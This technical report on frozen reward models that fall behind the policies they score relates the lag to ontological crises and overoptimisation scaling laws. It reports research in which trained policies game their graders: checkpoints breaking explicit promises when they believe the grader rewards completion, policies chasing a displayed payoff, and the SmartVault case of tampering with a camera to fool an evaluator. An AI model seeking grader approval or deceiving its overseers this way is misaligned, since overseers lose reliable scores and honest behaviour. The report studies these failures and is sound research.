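# Fixed Learned Evaluators and the Growing World Models of the Policies They Score

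## When a lagging evaluator would count as an ontological crisis

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by making the answers or actions that earn a high score, called the reward, more likely. The model in training is called the policy. The score often comes from an evaluator, a second model that has learned to judge the policy's behaviour. A common kind of evaluator is the reward model, a network that learns from comparisons between answers to give each answer a single score. Developers often keep the evaluator frozen, meaning that they do not update it while the policy trains, so the policy may learn to draw distinctions that its evaluator cannot.

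This resembles an ontological crisis, a problem that Peter de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and distinctions in which it represents the world. A crisis occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology and its goal, which was defined in the old one, is not well defined in the new one.

A frozen evaluator can fall behind its policy in three ways. The answers it scores can change (distribution shift). Its features can fail to capture a difference that affects true quality (a missing distinction). Or, if it reads the policy's internal activations, those activations can change meaning (representation drift). All three produce bad scores late in training, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different causes and need different fixes. Only representation drift leaves a score undefined in de Blanc's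 sense.

### Three ways to fall behind

In a typical reward model, an encoder turns an answer s into a list of numbers φ(s), called its features. A small head g then turns these features into a score, g(φ(s)).

Distribution shift can make a reward model's scores unreliable even when its encoder represents the new inputs well. Suppose the reward model was trained on half-page proofs, and the policy has started to write ten-page ones. The features may still capture every step, but the head had no labels for proofs that long, so its scores for them are guesses extrapolated from shorter proofs. New labels for long proofs will fix this.

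Fresh labels help much less when φ is missing a distinction. If a sound proof and a subtly flawed one produce the same φ, the head receives the same input for both and must give them the same score. Even a million more labels would only make the estimate of that shared score more precise.

Representation drift affects evaluators that read the policy's hidden states, its internal activations while it processes a text, instead of the text itself. For example, a head might learn early in training that a large value along some direction of the activations goes with sound proofs. As training continues, the policy's weights change, and the network comes to use that direction for something else. The same head then gives the same proof a different score.

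In de Blanc's setting, an agent's goal is a utility function, which gives a number to each state of its old ontology, and a state of the new ontology has no utility until someone supplies a map back to the old one. Representation drift fits this description. The head is defined on activations produced by the old weights, and after the update no one has specified which old activation a new one corresponds to. The head can still compute a score, because the new vector has as many entries as the old, but the score is no longer tied to what it was supposed to measure.

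By contrast, a reward model that reads text can still score every text however much the policy learns, because the set of possible texts stays the same. De Blanc recognized that an agent whose utility depends only on its percepts, meaning its sensory inputs, similarly avoids an ontological crisis, because the set of possible percept sequences does not change with its ontology. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way. De Blanc still thought this a poor trade-off, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the agent's builders care about. Text-reading reward models make the same trade-off, and their characteristic failure is to give the same score to states that the policy distinguishes.

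### Sound proofs and flawed proofs

A small example shows how much of the damage each repair undoes. A policy writes proofs, and a sound proof has true worth U = 1 while a subtly flawed one has U = 0. The policy's internal states distinguish the two kinds of proof, but the evaluator's features do not. Careful labellers mark a batch in which 90% of the proofs are sound. The evaluator has to give every proof in the batch the same score, and the score that minimizes squared error is the average label, 0.9.

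Now let the mix change until only 10 proofs in every hundred are sound. The frozen evaluator still returns 0.9 for all of them, and its mean squared error is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.001 + 0.729 = 0.73.

Suppose the developers notice, label a new batch and refit. The score drops to the new average, 0.1, and the error becomes

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09.

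Relabelling has reduced the error by 0.64, the square of the distance between the old score and the new one. Removing the remaining 0.09 requires new features. The error on the original mix was also 0.09, so anyone who watched only this figure would conclude that the refit had fully restored the evaluator.

The refit lowers the score of sound proofs from 0.9, which was close to their true worth, to 0.1. Suppose the policy can also give an honest partial answer worth 0.3, which both evaluators score correctly. The frozen evaluator correctly ranks a sound proof above the partial answer, but the refitted one ranks it below, even though the proof is worth more than three times as much. Training against the refitted evaluator would push the policy away from sound and flawed proofs at the same rate, because both get the same score.

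The mix can shift toward flawed proofs even when the score rates flawed and sound proofs equally, if flawed proofs are easier to produce, shorter, or more often within the policy's reach on hard problems. This shift is also hard to detect. Every proof in the example has the same features, so the distribution of φ(s) doesn't change, and an alarm that monitored the evaluator's features for unfamiliar inputs would not go off while the error rose eightfold.

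The general form is a standard identity. For any head g, with all averages taken over the answers that the policy now produces,

E[(U − g(φ(s)))²] = E[(g(φ(s)) − E[U | φ(s)])²] + E[Var(U | φ(s))].

E[U | φ(s)] is the average true worth of all answers that share the features φ(s), which is the best score any head can give them. The first term on the right measures how far the head is from that best fit. With enough labels and a flexible enough head, it falls to zero. The second term is the spread of true worth among answers with identical features. It does not contain g, so no change to the head can reduce it. The cross term vanishes because, among answers with the same features, the deviations of U from its average cancel. In the example, the first term was 0.64 and the second was 0.09.

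If a fraction p of the proofs in a group are sound, the floor is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when half are sound, falls to about 0.01 when one in a hundred is, and reaches zero when none are. A low floor therefore doesn't show that the evaluator is good. The policy may have stopped writing sound proofs, leaving none for the evaluator to miss.

The same division appears in other areas of learning theory. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026), which analyses algorithms that learn the value of states by repeated fitting, calls the irreducible part aliasing. When an observation hides a variable relevant to reward, some fitting error remains until the representation becomes richer or the system tracks a belief about the hidden variable. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026), which concerns models of what an agent's actions change, separates estimation error from representation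 error. Estimation error comes from imperfect learning of the features' behaviour. Representation error remains even with perfect learning if the features cannot express the reward. Adding features reduces representation error but can increase estimation error, because there is more to learn from the same data.

Richer features create a further problem when the labels come from many people. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study preference comparisons with cross-entropy loss, whereas the proof example used direct labels and squared error. They show that the excess loss of any reward of the form g(φ) splits exactly into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss is the information that φ discards by merging answers, and the agreement cost measures how far the pooled preferences are from fitting any single scale.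 In their example with three answers, people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each two times in three. A coarse φ that merges the first and third answers must wrongly predict an even split between them. A fine φ that separates all three preserves the whole cycle, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues found that as the representation got finer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often smallest at an intermediate size. This complicates the advice to add features until the evaluator makes every distinction the policy makes. The advice probably holds for judging whether proofs are sound, since competent labellers should agree about a gap in an argument once someone has pointed it out. But an evaluator that makes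 finer distinctions may fit its labels worse on matters of taste.

### Whether the score is anybody's goal

So far, this report has treated the score as an estimate of worth. But an ontological crisis happens to an agent with a goal, and if the policy never adopts the score as its goal, it is not obvious which agent would be having the crisis.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the best-known argument that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimizers, which Turner defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without task completion to task completion without reward. In Turner's account, when a reward arrives, the learning algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern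 trash and bins. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, that knowledge does not give it a reason to seize the button, because no reward ever strengthened computations about the button.

Turner rejects the objection that training, by selecting for high reward, should produce agents that pursue it. By the same reasoning, evolution should have produced creatures that pursue genetic fitness, but it produced creatures that care about food, friends and children. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching goals and for reaching red things. Textbook theorems do guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, but only with exhaustive exploration, which no real system could survive.

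The essay's second strand bears more directly on de Blanc. A utility function ranks outcomes, whereas reward, for Turner, is closer to a schedule of reinforcement meant to build certain habits of thought into a network. A good schedule need not rank outcomes correctly, since a trainer may reasonably reward a beginner's step that has no value in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also point out, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, that learned reward functions often express a mixture of what people want for its own sake and what people believe will help to get it. Together with the preference cycles above, which no scale of value can represent, these points make a reward model look like a rather poor candidate for anyone's utility function.

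Turner later limited the essay's claim to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the algorithm adjusts the policy directly and does not plan with a model of the world. These methods include PPO and REINFORCE, which have been used for much of the training of language models. The limited claim does not cover systems that search against a learned evaluator at run time, and the replies to the essay are strong on these systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, gives best-of-n sampling as a clear example. A language model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system chooses by score whether or not the network has come to value the score. The discussion makes a similar case for AlphaGo, which picks Go moves by an estimate of winning chances plus a bonus for exploration. The estimate combines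 a learned value function with the results of simulated games.

AlphaGo's simulated games end in real wins and losses, so the results can correct a mistaken value function as the search goes on. Best-of-n has no such results to correct a frozen reward model, and a larger n only brings the choice closer to whatever the reward model scores highest, errors included. In the proof example, all the proofs tie at 0.9 and nine in ten have a flaw, so the system returns a flawed proof nine times in ten whether n is 2 or 2,000.

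A subtler reply in the same discussion challenges Turner's claim with an example from reinforcement learning, the setting the claim is about. An agent chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the levers are swapped, as Turner would predict. A recurrent network, which has a memory, is instead trained on many such swaps and given the history of its own rewards. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, with no further training. The outer algorithm does no planning or modeling, yet it has produced an inner procedure that tracks the reward and chooses the lever that gives it.

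This argument shows what can happen, but whether it happens in language models is an empirical question, and recent evidence weighs against Turner's original expectation. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained policies in a synthetic world where a display showed the payoff. These policies chased the displayed payoff in domains they had not met in training, gave up the true task for it, and kept following the display when the experimenters rewrote it. Policies that had never received the display as input did not. In one respect this agrees with Turner's mechanism, since training can strengthen computations about a payoff only if the policy already has them. Large language models do have them, because their training text covers rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, a point Turner has since partly conceded.

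*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

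The effect is large, and it grew with training. It does not quite meet Turner's definition, because here the reward came with completing the task, so no checkpoint had to choose reward over completion. The method also does not distinguish a policy that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for some further end, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge. The safest reading is that, by the late checkpoint, the policy's growing world model included a working model of its grader, and the policy often acted on it.

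The ontological question arises in another form for a policy whose behavior depends on its concept of what the grader rewards, because that concept has clear content only while there is a grader. Højmark and colleagues observe that without one, the approval such a policy was tracking is undefined. This problem arises in the policy, and it is closer to de Blanc's problem than anything that happens inside a text-reading reward model.

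Whether a lagging evaluator counts as an ontological crisis depends on how the system uses it. If the system consults the evaluator in order to choose, as in best-of-n, the evaluator acts as a utility function, and the goal leaves out whatever the evaluator cannot detect. If the evaluator only supplies training updates, Turner is right that nothing forces the policy to value the score, and calling the lag a crisis is at best an analogy. The problem in the proof example remains in both cases. If a score cannot separate sound proofs from flawed ones, training on it does not favor the sound ones, whatever goals the policy ends up with.

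### The case for taking the analogy seriously

Someone chose the evaluator's labels for a purpose, and that purpose has to carry over to answers nobody had in mind at the time. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong treats this as one instance of a very general problem he calls model splintering, in which a goal or safety measure makes sense in one imperfect model of the world but becomes ambiguous in the next, better one.

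In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments in which it applies, and a probability distribution that connects them. A refinement is a better model that covers at least the same situations, together with a projection q that maps each detailed environment to a coarse one by dropping the new details. A reward function R* on the new model is an acceptable successor to the old R if it agrees with R wherever the old model applied, so that R*(e) = R(q(e)). R usually has many acceptable successors, and it splinters when several natural ones disagree about environments that can now occur.

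His running example, borrowed from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has red smooth cubes and blue furry eggs. Rewarding each red object and rewarding each smooth object give identical totals until a red furry cube appears. Greater detail alone does no harm. If some of the cubes turn out to be reddish purple but cubes and eggs are still clearly distinct, every natural successor to the old goal gives the same answer, so the goal carries over.

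For a reward model that reads text, the encoder φ acts as the projection. It discards whatever it cannot represent, so when the policy learns to distinguish finer states, each one automatically inherits the old score. The score is therefore never undefined. The analogy to an ontological crisis is still partly apt, because the goal has been extended to the new states without anyone choosing how.

The proof example would be a true case of splintering if every labelled proof had been sound. With labels from a 90/10 mix of sound and flawed proofs, the score of 0.9 was a compromise between two known kinds of case, which is ordinary regression with poor features. With only sound proofs, the evaluator would have learned a score of 1, and two rules would have fitted the labels perfectly, one rewarding soundness and the other rewarding anything with these features. Armstrong suggests treating disagreement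 among the successors as a signal to ask people for guidance or to act more cautiously. That is sensible for an agent that can represent the disagreement. An evaluator whose features merge the two kinds of proof cannot, so any warning would have to come from the policy's side or from a third model.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to get that warning. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a SmartVault, a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. One network predicts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions. A second network, the learned evaluator, is trained on human judgements to score the predicted video. At run time, the system searches for actions that lead to a high score. Some actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and produce a video just like that of a safe diamond. The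 predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the video. The evaluator receives only the video, so it gives both outcomes the same score.

ARC's proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra head that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers can train it only on cases that people understand, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when a plan is clever enough to fool the person. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them. It clearly resembles a policy that has learned to model its grader.

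Translation looks easy if the predictor records what is at each point in space, because the human notion of being inside the vault is a function of those records. But the best predictive model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber" in any simple way, and it is then unclear how anyone would label its states. Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty ontology mismatch. It is de Blanc's missing map, with the old ontology in human heads and the new one in a trained network. The reporter is also exposed to representation drift, so even a perfect translator would need checking again after the predictor is trained further.

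The ARC report does not claim to know how likely a mismatch of this kind is. It uses a worst-case method, in which a counterexample counts if it is merely possible. It considers a clean break in fundamental physics, with an AI that reasons about strings where people reason about atoms, a helpful picture but an unlikely event. It is more concerned about messy internal concepts that people would not recognise as concepts at all, and is unsure whether the mismatch problem made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved. The report is good evidence that the problem is coherent and that simple training schemes do not rule it out, but not that any existing evaluator suffers from it.

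### Telling the three apart

Experiments can distinguish the three lags better than intuition can, because the lags respond differently to the same interventions. The table assumes that the experimenters have kept the evaluator's original training texts and labels. The first two results columns describe an evaluator that reads text, and the last describes one that reads the policy's activations.

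| Intervention | Distribution shift | Missing distinction | Representation drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the original texts again after the policy has trained further | Scores unchanged | Scores unchanged | Scores change |
| Refit the head on the original texts and labels, using current activations where the evaluator reads them | No improvement | No improvement | Much of the error goes |
| Refit the head on many labels for new answers | Error falls close to zero | Error stops at a floor | Error falls, and returns as training continues |
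| Score matched pairs that differ only in the flaw | After relabelling, the pairs separate | The pairs tie, before and after relabelling | The pairs separated under the old weights and may not now |

Re-scoring the original texts is the easiest test and the most decisive. A frozen evaluator that reads text will always pass, even if it has other faults, because it gives the same text the same score. If the evaluator reads the policy's activations and its scores for the same texts have changed, the meaning of the activations must have changed, and using an archived copy of the old policy should restore the old scores.

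The floor in the third row is harder to interpret, because noise in the labels also produces one. If labellers contradict each other at random about the same proof, no features will predict their verdicts. To tell the two causes apart, one can train an evaluator with a richer encoder on the same labels. If its error on fresh proofs falls below the floor, the proofs contained the relevant information and the first encoder discarded it. Failing to recover the distinction from the old features with a linear classifier is weaker evidence that the encoder discarded it, because the features may carry it in a form that such a classifier cannot use.

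Matched pairs are worth building because the lags so often occur together. In the proof example, a new batch of labels cuts the error from 0.73 to 0.09, and developers who stopped there would conclude that the problem was distribution shift and that they had fixed it. If they had also tested a dozen proofs, each in a sound version and a version with one broken step, they would have found that the evaluator gave both versions the same score in all twelve pairs.

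## A frozen reward model under increasing optimisation

Representation drift cannot affect a frozen reward model that reads text, so if its scores go wrong, the cause must be distribution shift, a missing distinction, or both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reported the founding experiment on this case. It measured overoptimisation, which means training against an evaluator past the point where true quality stops rising and begins to fall.

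### The gold-model experiment

Measuring true quality with human labellers would have taken far too many labels, so Gao and colleagues instead defined quality as the score given by a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already been trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions.

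They then pushed the policy's answers towards high proxy scores using either best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged, or reinforcement learning with PPO, which changes them. They used KL distance to measure how far each method had moved the distribution of answers from the starting policy's. For best-of-n, this distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

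The fitted curves give the gold score, relative to the starting policy's average, as a function of d, the square root of the KL distance. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola with slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the curves gives the heights of the peaks.

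| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain has gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions matched the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They kept the formula for reinforcement learning for more practical reasons. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start, but the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

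Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy, and larger proxies did better because their β was lower. Small changes in β have a large effect there because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. In an invented example with α = 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55 and roughly doubles its height.

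More data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the trends in α and β were less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655.

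One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge, though most people would prefer the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, and any gap between the gold model and human judgement is additional, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

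### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants with the help of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with proxy score x, the average gold score is then

x × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

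If the noise varies as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score, so the return is smaller but never negative. Noise of this kind can explain why the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot explain a fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as a measure of this noise.

They attribute the fall to β, which they think mostly reflects the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and optimisation will push the policy to lengths where longer answers are no longer better. They add that this failure can also be seen as the proxy not depending on all the relevant features. For the present question, distribution shift and a missing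 distinction are different diagnoses, but β is a single fitted constant that covers both.

The proxy and gold models stayed frozen, and the main reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so only optimisation changed the policy's answers. Adding a penalty acted like stopping early, and the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy stayed the same. The experiment gives no direct evidence on whether the policy learned to draw distinctions that the proxy could not, because nobody measured the policy's representations.

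If β does reflect unfamiliar answers, a frozen reward model should get worse at ranking the policy's own answers as training goes on. At several points in training, *D2PO* (2024) measured how often a static reward model agreed with the gold model about which of two answers from the current policy was better. Agreement generally declined, most clearly on the Word Collector and Math tasks, and at some points it was about 50%, which is chance level. Part of the decline may be because a policy's answers become more alike as it settles on one way of answering, and similar answers are harder for any evaluator to rank.

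LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, avoided that problem by altering the text instead of training a policy. Their reward model judged English summaries with 72.3% accuracy. Translating the source posts into French, Spanish or German lowered accuracy to 70.3%, and translating the summaries instead lowered it to 65.7%. When they scrambled words at random, lightly scrambled summaries harmed calibration most, because accuracy dropped faster than the model's confidence. With heavy scrambling, confidence dropped too. A policy's gradual drift is closer to the light scrambling, although neither translation nor scrambling looks much like what training does to a policy.

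A frozen reward model does not always become less accurate as a policy is optimised against it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a language-model judge through 100 steps of reinforcement learning and compared its scores on all 25,600 of the policy's answers with an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy never found answers that the judge systematically overrated. The judge's calibration error on these new answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same network. However, the optimisation pressure may have been too weak to expose many of the judge's flaws. The run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

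### Why more of the old data may not help

A learned model can be accurate even on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who knows that a curve is a parabola, for example, can extrapolate it from a few points. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that overoptimisation requires both unfamiliar inputs and a misspecified reward model, one for which no parameter setting reproduces the true preferences everywhere.

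Suppose the true quality of an answer x pages long is 4x − x², which peaks at two pages. The starting policy writes answers with lengths spread evenly between zero and one page, and the reward model can only fit straight lines. The best-fitting line for these answers is 3x + 1/6, so the reward model favours length. Optimisation drives the policy to answers of three to four pages, where the line predicts that quality rises from about 9 to 12, but true quality falls from 3 to 0. The best-fitting line for those answers is 12 1/6 − 3x, which penalises length as strongly as the old line rewarded it. More labels for short answers would not correct the reward model, because the old line is already the best fit for them.

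Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument for reward models in general. With unlimited comparisons between the starting policy's answers, training finds the parameters that best fit those answers. If the reward model is misspecified, these usually differ from the parameters that best fit the trained policy's answers, so adding more of the old data moves the reward model closer to the wrong parameters.

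A reward model that could fit parabolas would avoid this problem, because enough labels for short answers would reveal the whole curve, including the part that nobody had sampled. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this. If the model class contains the truth, ordinary fitting on the old data alone does as well on the new data as any method could, up to a constant factor. The excess error scales as Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of old examples and the matrices I_S and I_T describe how precisely the old and new data pin down each parameter. The trace is large when the rewards for new answers depend on something the old data barely reveal, such as the curvature in the example, and an accurate fit can then require a great many old examples.

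Researchers disagree about whether real reward models are misspecified. Ge and colleagues think modern networks are expressive enough to come close to containing the truth. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences generally lie outside the model class. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise treats reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting an evaluator's errors, as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. If Ge and colleagues are right about reward models, overoptimisation comes from a shortage of data and should fade as datasets grow. The gold-model experiments cannot settle this, because a proxy much smaller than its gold model is fairly likely to be misspecified from the start.

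A model can also be misspecified without missing a distinction. The straight-line model receives the length of every answer as an input and fails because its head is too rigid. An evaluator whose features merge sound and flawed proofs is misspecified too, but a more flexible head would not fix it.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The obvious remedy is to collect labels for the new answers. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one called importance weighting, which reuses the old labels and gives more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

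w = [π_now(a) / π_start(a)] × [π_now(b) / π_start(b)],

where a and b are the two answers and each π is the probability that a policy gives to an answer. Human preferences drop out of the ratio, because a labeller's choice between two given texts does not depend on which policy wrote them.

In the earlier proof example, each old flawed proof would get a weight of 9 and each old sound proof a weight of 1/9. Refitting with these weights would have the same effect as relabelling, without new labels. The same error would remain, because reweighting cannot separate proofs that the features don't distinguish.

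Reweighting the old data is difficult in practice because it may contain very few answers of the new kind. Suppose the starting policy writes a long answer once in 10,000 times and the trained policy always writes one. A pair of long answers then gets a weight of 100 million, but a dataset of 278,496 pairs, the number Ackermann and colleagues used, would almost certainly contain no such pair.

The first test of the method was a toy problem with a bumpy reward over a two-dimensional space and a reward model of only four hidden units. The frozen reward model was accurate near the starting policy but soon became inaccurate as the policy moved. The true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting after every 200,000 samples, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the problem was designed so that the reward model would be misspecified.

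The language-model results look just as good at first. On a summarisation task with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Three rounds of the new method raised this to 73.6%. For a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three points.

Reweighting may not explain much of this. To keep the weights from growing too large, Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. As a result, no pair can gain more than 0.23% in weight, and a pair that has become 10²⁰ times less likely loses under 5%. Each round of the method also penalises distance from the previous round's policy instead of from the original one, which lets the policy move further from the original. In a test with a single random seed, standard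 PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the new penalty won 67.5%, and two rounds of the full method won 68.6%. The new penalty alone accounts for 7.9 points of the 9-point gain, and the remaining 1.1 is smaller than the usual variation between seeds. However, a third round raised the full method's win rate to 71.7%.

There are also independent reasons to doubt importance weighting. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that the weights affect a deep network early in training, but that their effect fades as training continues if the network can separate its training examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang and Chatterji, 2021) traced this fading to losses such as cross-entropy, the kind reward models normally use.

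The result for the new penalty fits poorly with the theory that motivated the method. The policy moved further from the original policy and improved, with the same frozen reward model still scoring it. The reward model was therefore still useful at those distances, and the original penalty had been limiting the policy's improvement.

### How far a given number of comparisons reaches

Developers who keep a reward model frozen need to know when to stop optimising against it. Gao and colleagues could predict this from the proxy's size but found no clean rule for the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies one, finding that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point.

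In their model, the quality of each answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy within KL distance K of one that chooses without any knowledge of quality can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The number of comparisons, M, sets a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about any other answer, so its expected quality is average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, which gives an expected gain of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

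The limits are equal when K is about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one cannot extract any more. Since K is roughly log n − 1 for best-of-n, the safe n grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. The achievable gain grows far more slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which multiplies the gain by only about 1.4 if p is near 1.

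Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for steeply diminishing returns. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, without training a policy.

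The theory explains why gold scores stop rising better than it explains why they fall. Its ideal proxy scores every answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so increasing KL too far brings no benefit but does no damage. For gold scores to fall, the proxy has to make confident errors on answers that its comparisons barely cover, as real proxies do when they extrapolate a rule about length.

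### Errors that training ignores or profits from

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) analyses which answers gain probability under policy gradient training and finds that some scoring errors do little harm. An answer that scores below the policy's current average generally loses probability, so it makes little difference whether a bad answer gets −0.2 or −0.9 if both are below that average. Errors on answers that the starting policy almost never writes are also negligible, because an answer's effect on training is proportional to its probability.

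This second finding does not rule out rare, overrated answers as a cause of overoptimisation, because the guarantee covers only a limited stretch of training. It requires misjudged answers to be exponentially rarer as the run gets longer. It also does not protect best-of-n, which looks for rare answers directly. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, found that on competition mathematics the wrong answer with the highest reward usually appeared fewer than five times among the samples. As n grew, the reward models more often replaced a correct choice with an incorrect one. Rare wrong answers are so numerous that some would rank highest even with an unbiased evaluator, but this does not as easily explain why the incorrect replacements became more frequent.

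Some reward errors even help. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer, accurate rewards make it stall there. Wrongly scoring that answer at −1 sends the policy straight to the best one. They saw something similar when they trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for meeting a single constraint could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both let it learn both.

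The all-or-nothing reward makes fewer distinctions, since it gives half-right and wholly wrong answers the same score, yet it can train a better policy. An evaluator can therefore lag behind its policy, and lose accuracy in the way *D2PO* reports, without making training worse. Shang and colleagues designed a measure of accuracy not to penalise harmless errors, but across 13 reward models and four language models, even this measure had a correlation below 0.4 with the improvement each reward model produced. Their proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy, but the correlation comes from ordinary training runs.

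### Which lag this is

The best-of-n results are the strongest evidence against calling this case an ontological crisis. The same network, with the same weights and concepts, generated every answer from the first to the sixty-thousandth, yet the gold score could still rise and then fall as n increased. Calling this a crisis would imply that a policy can outgrow its evaluator just by being sampled more often.

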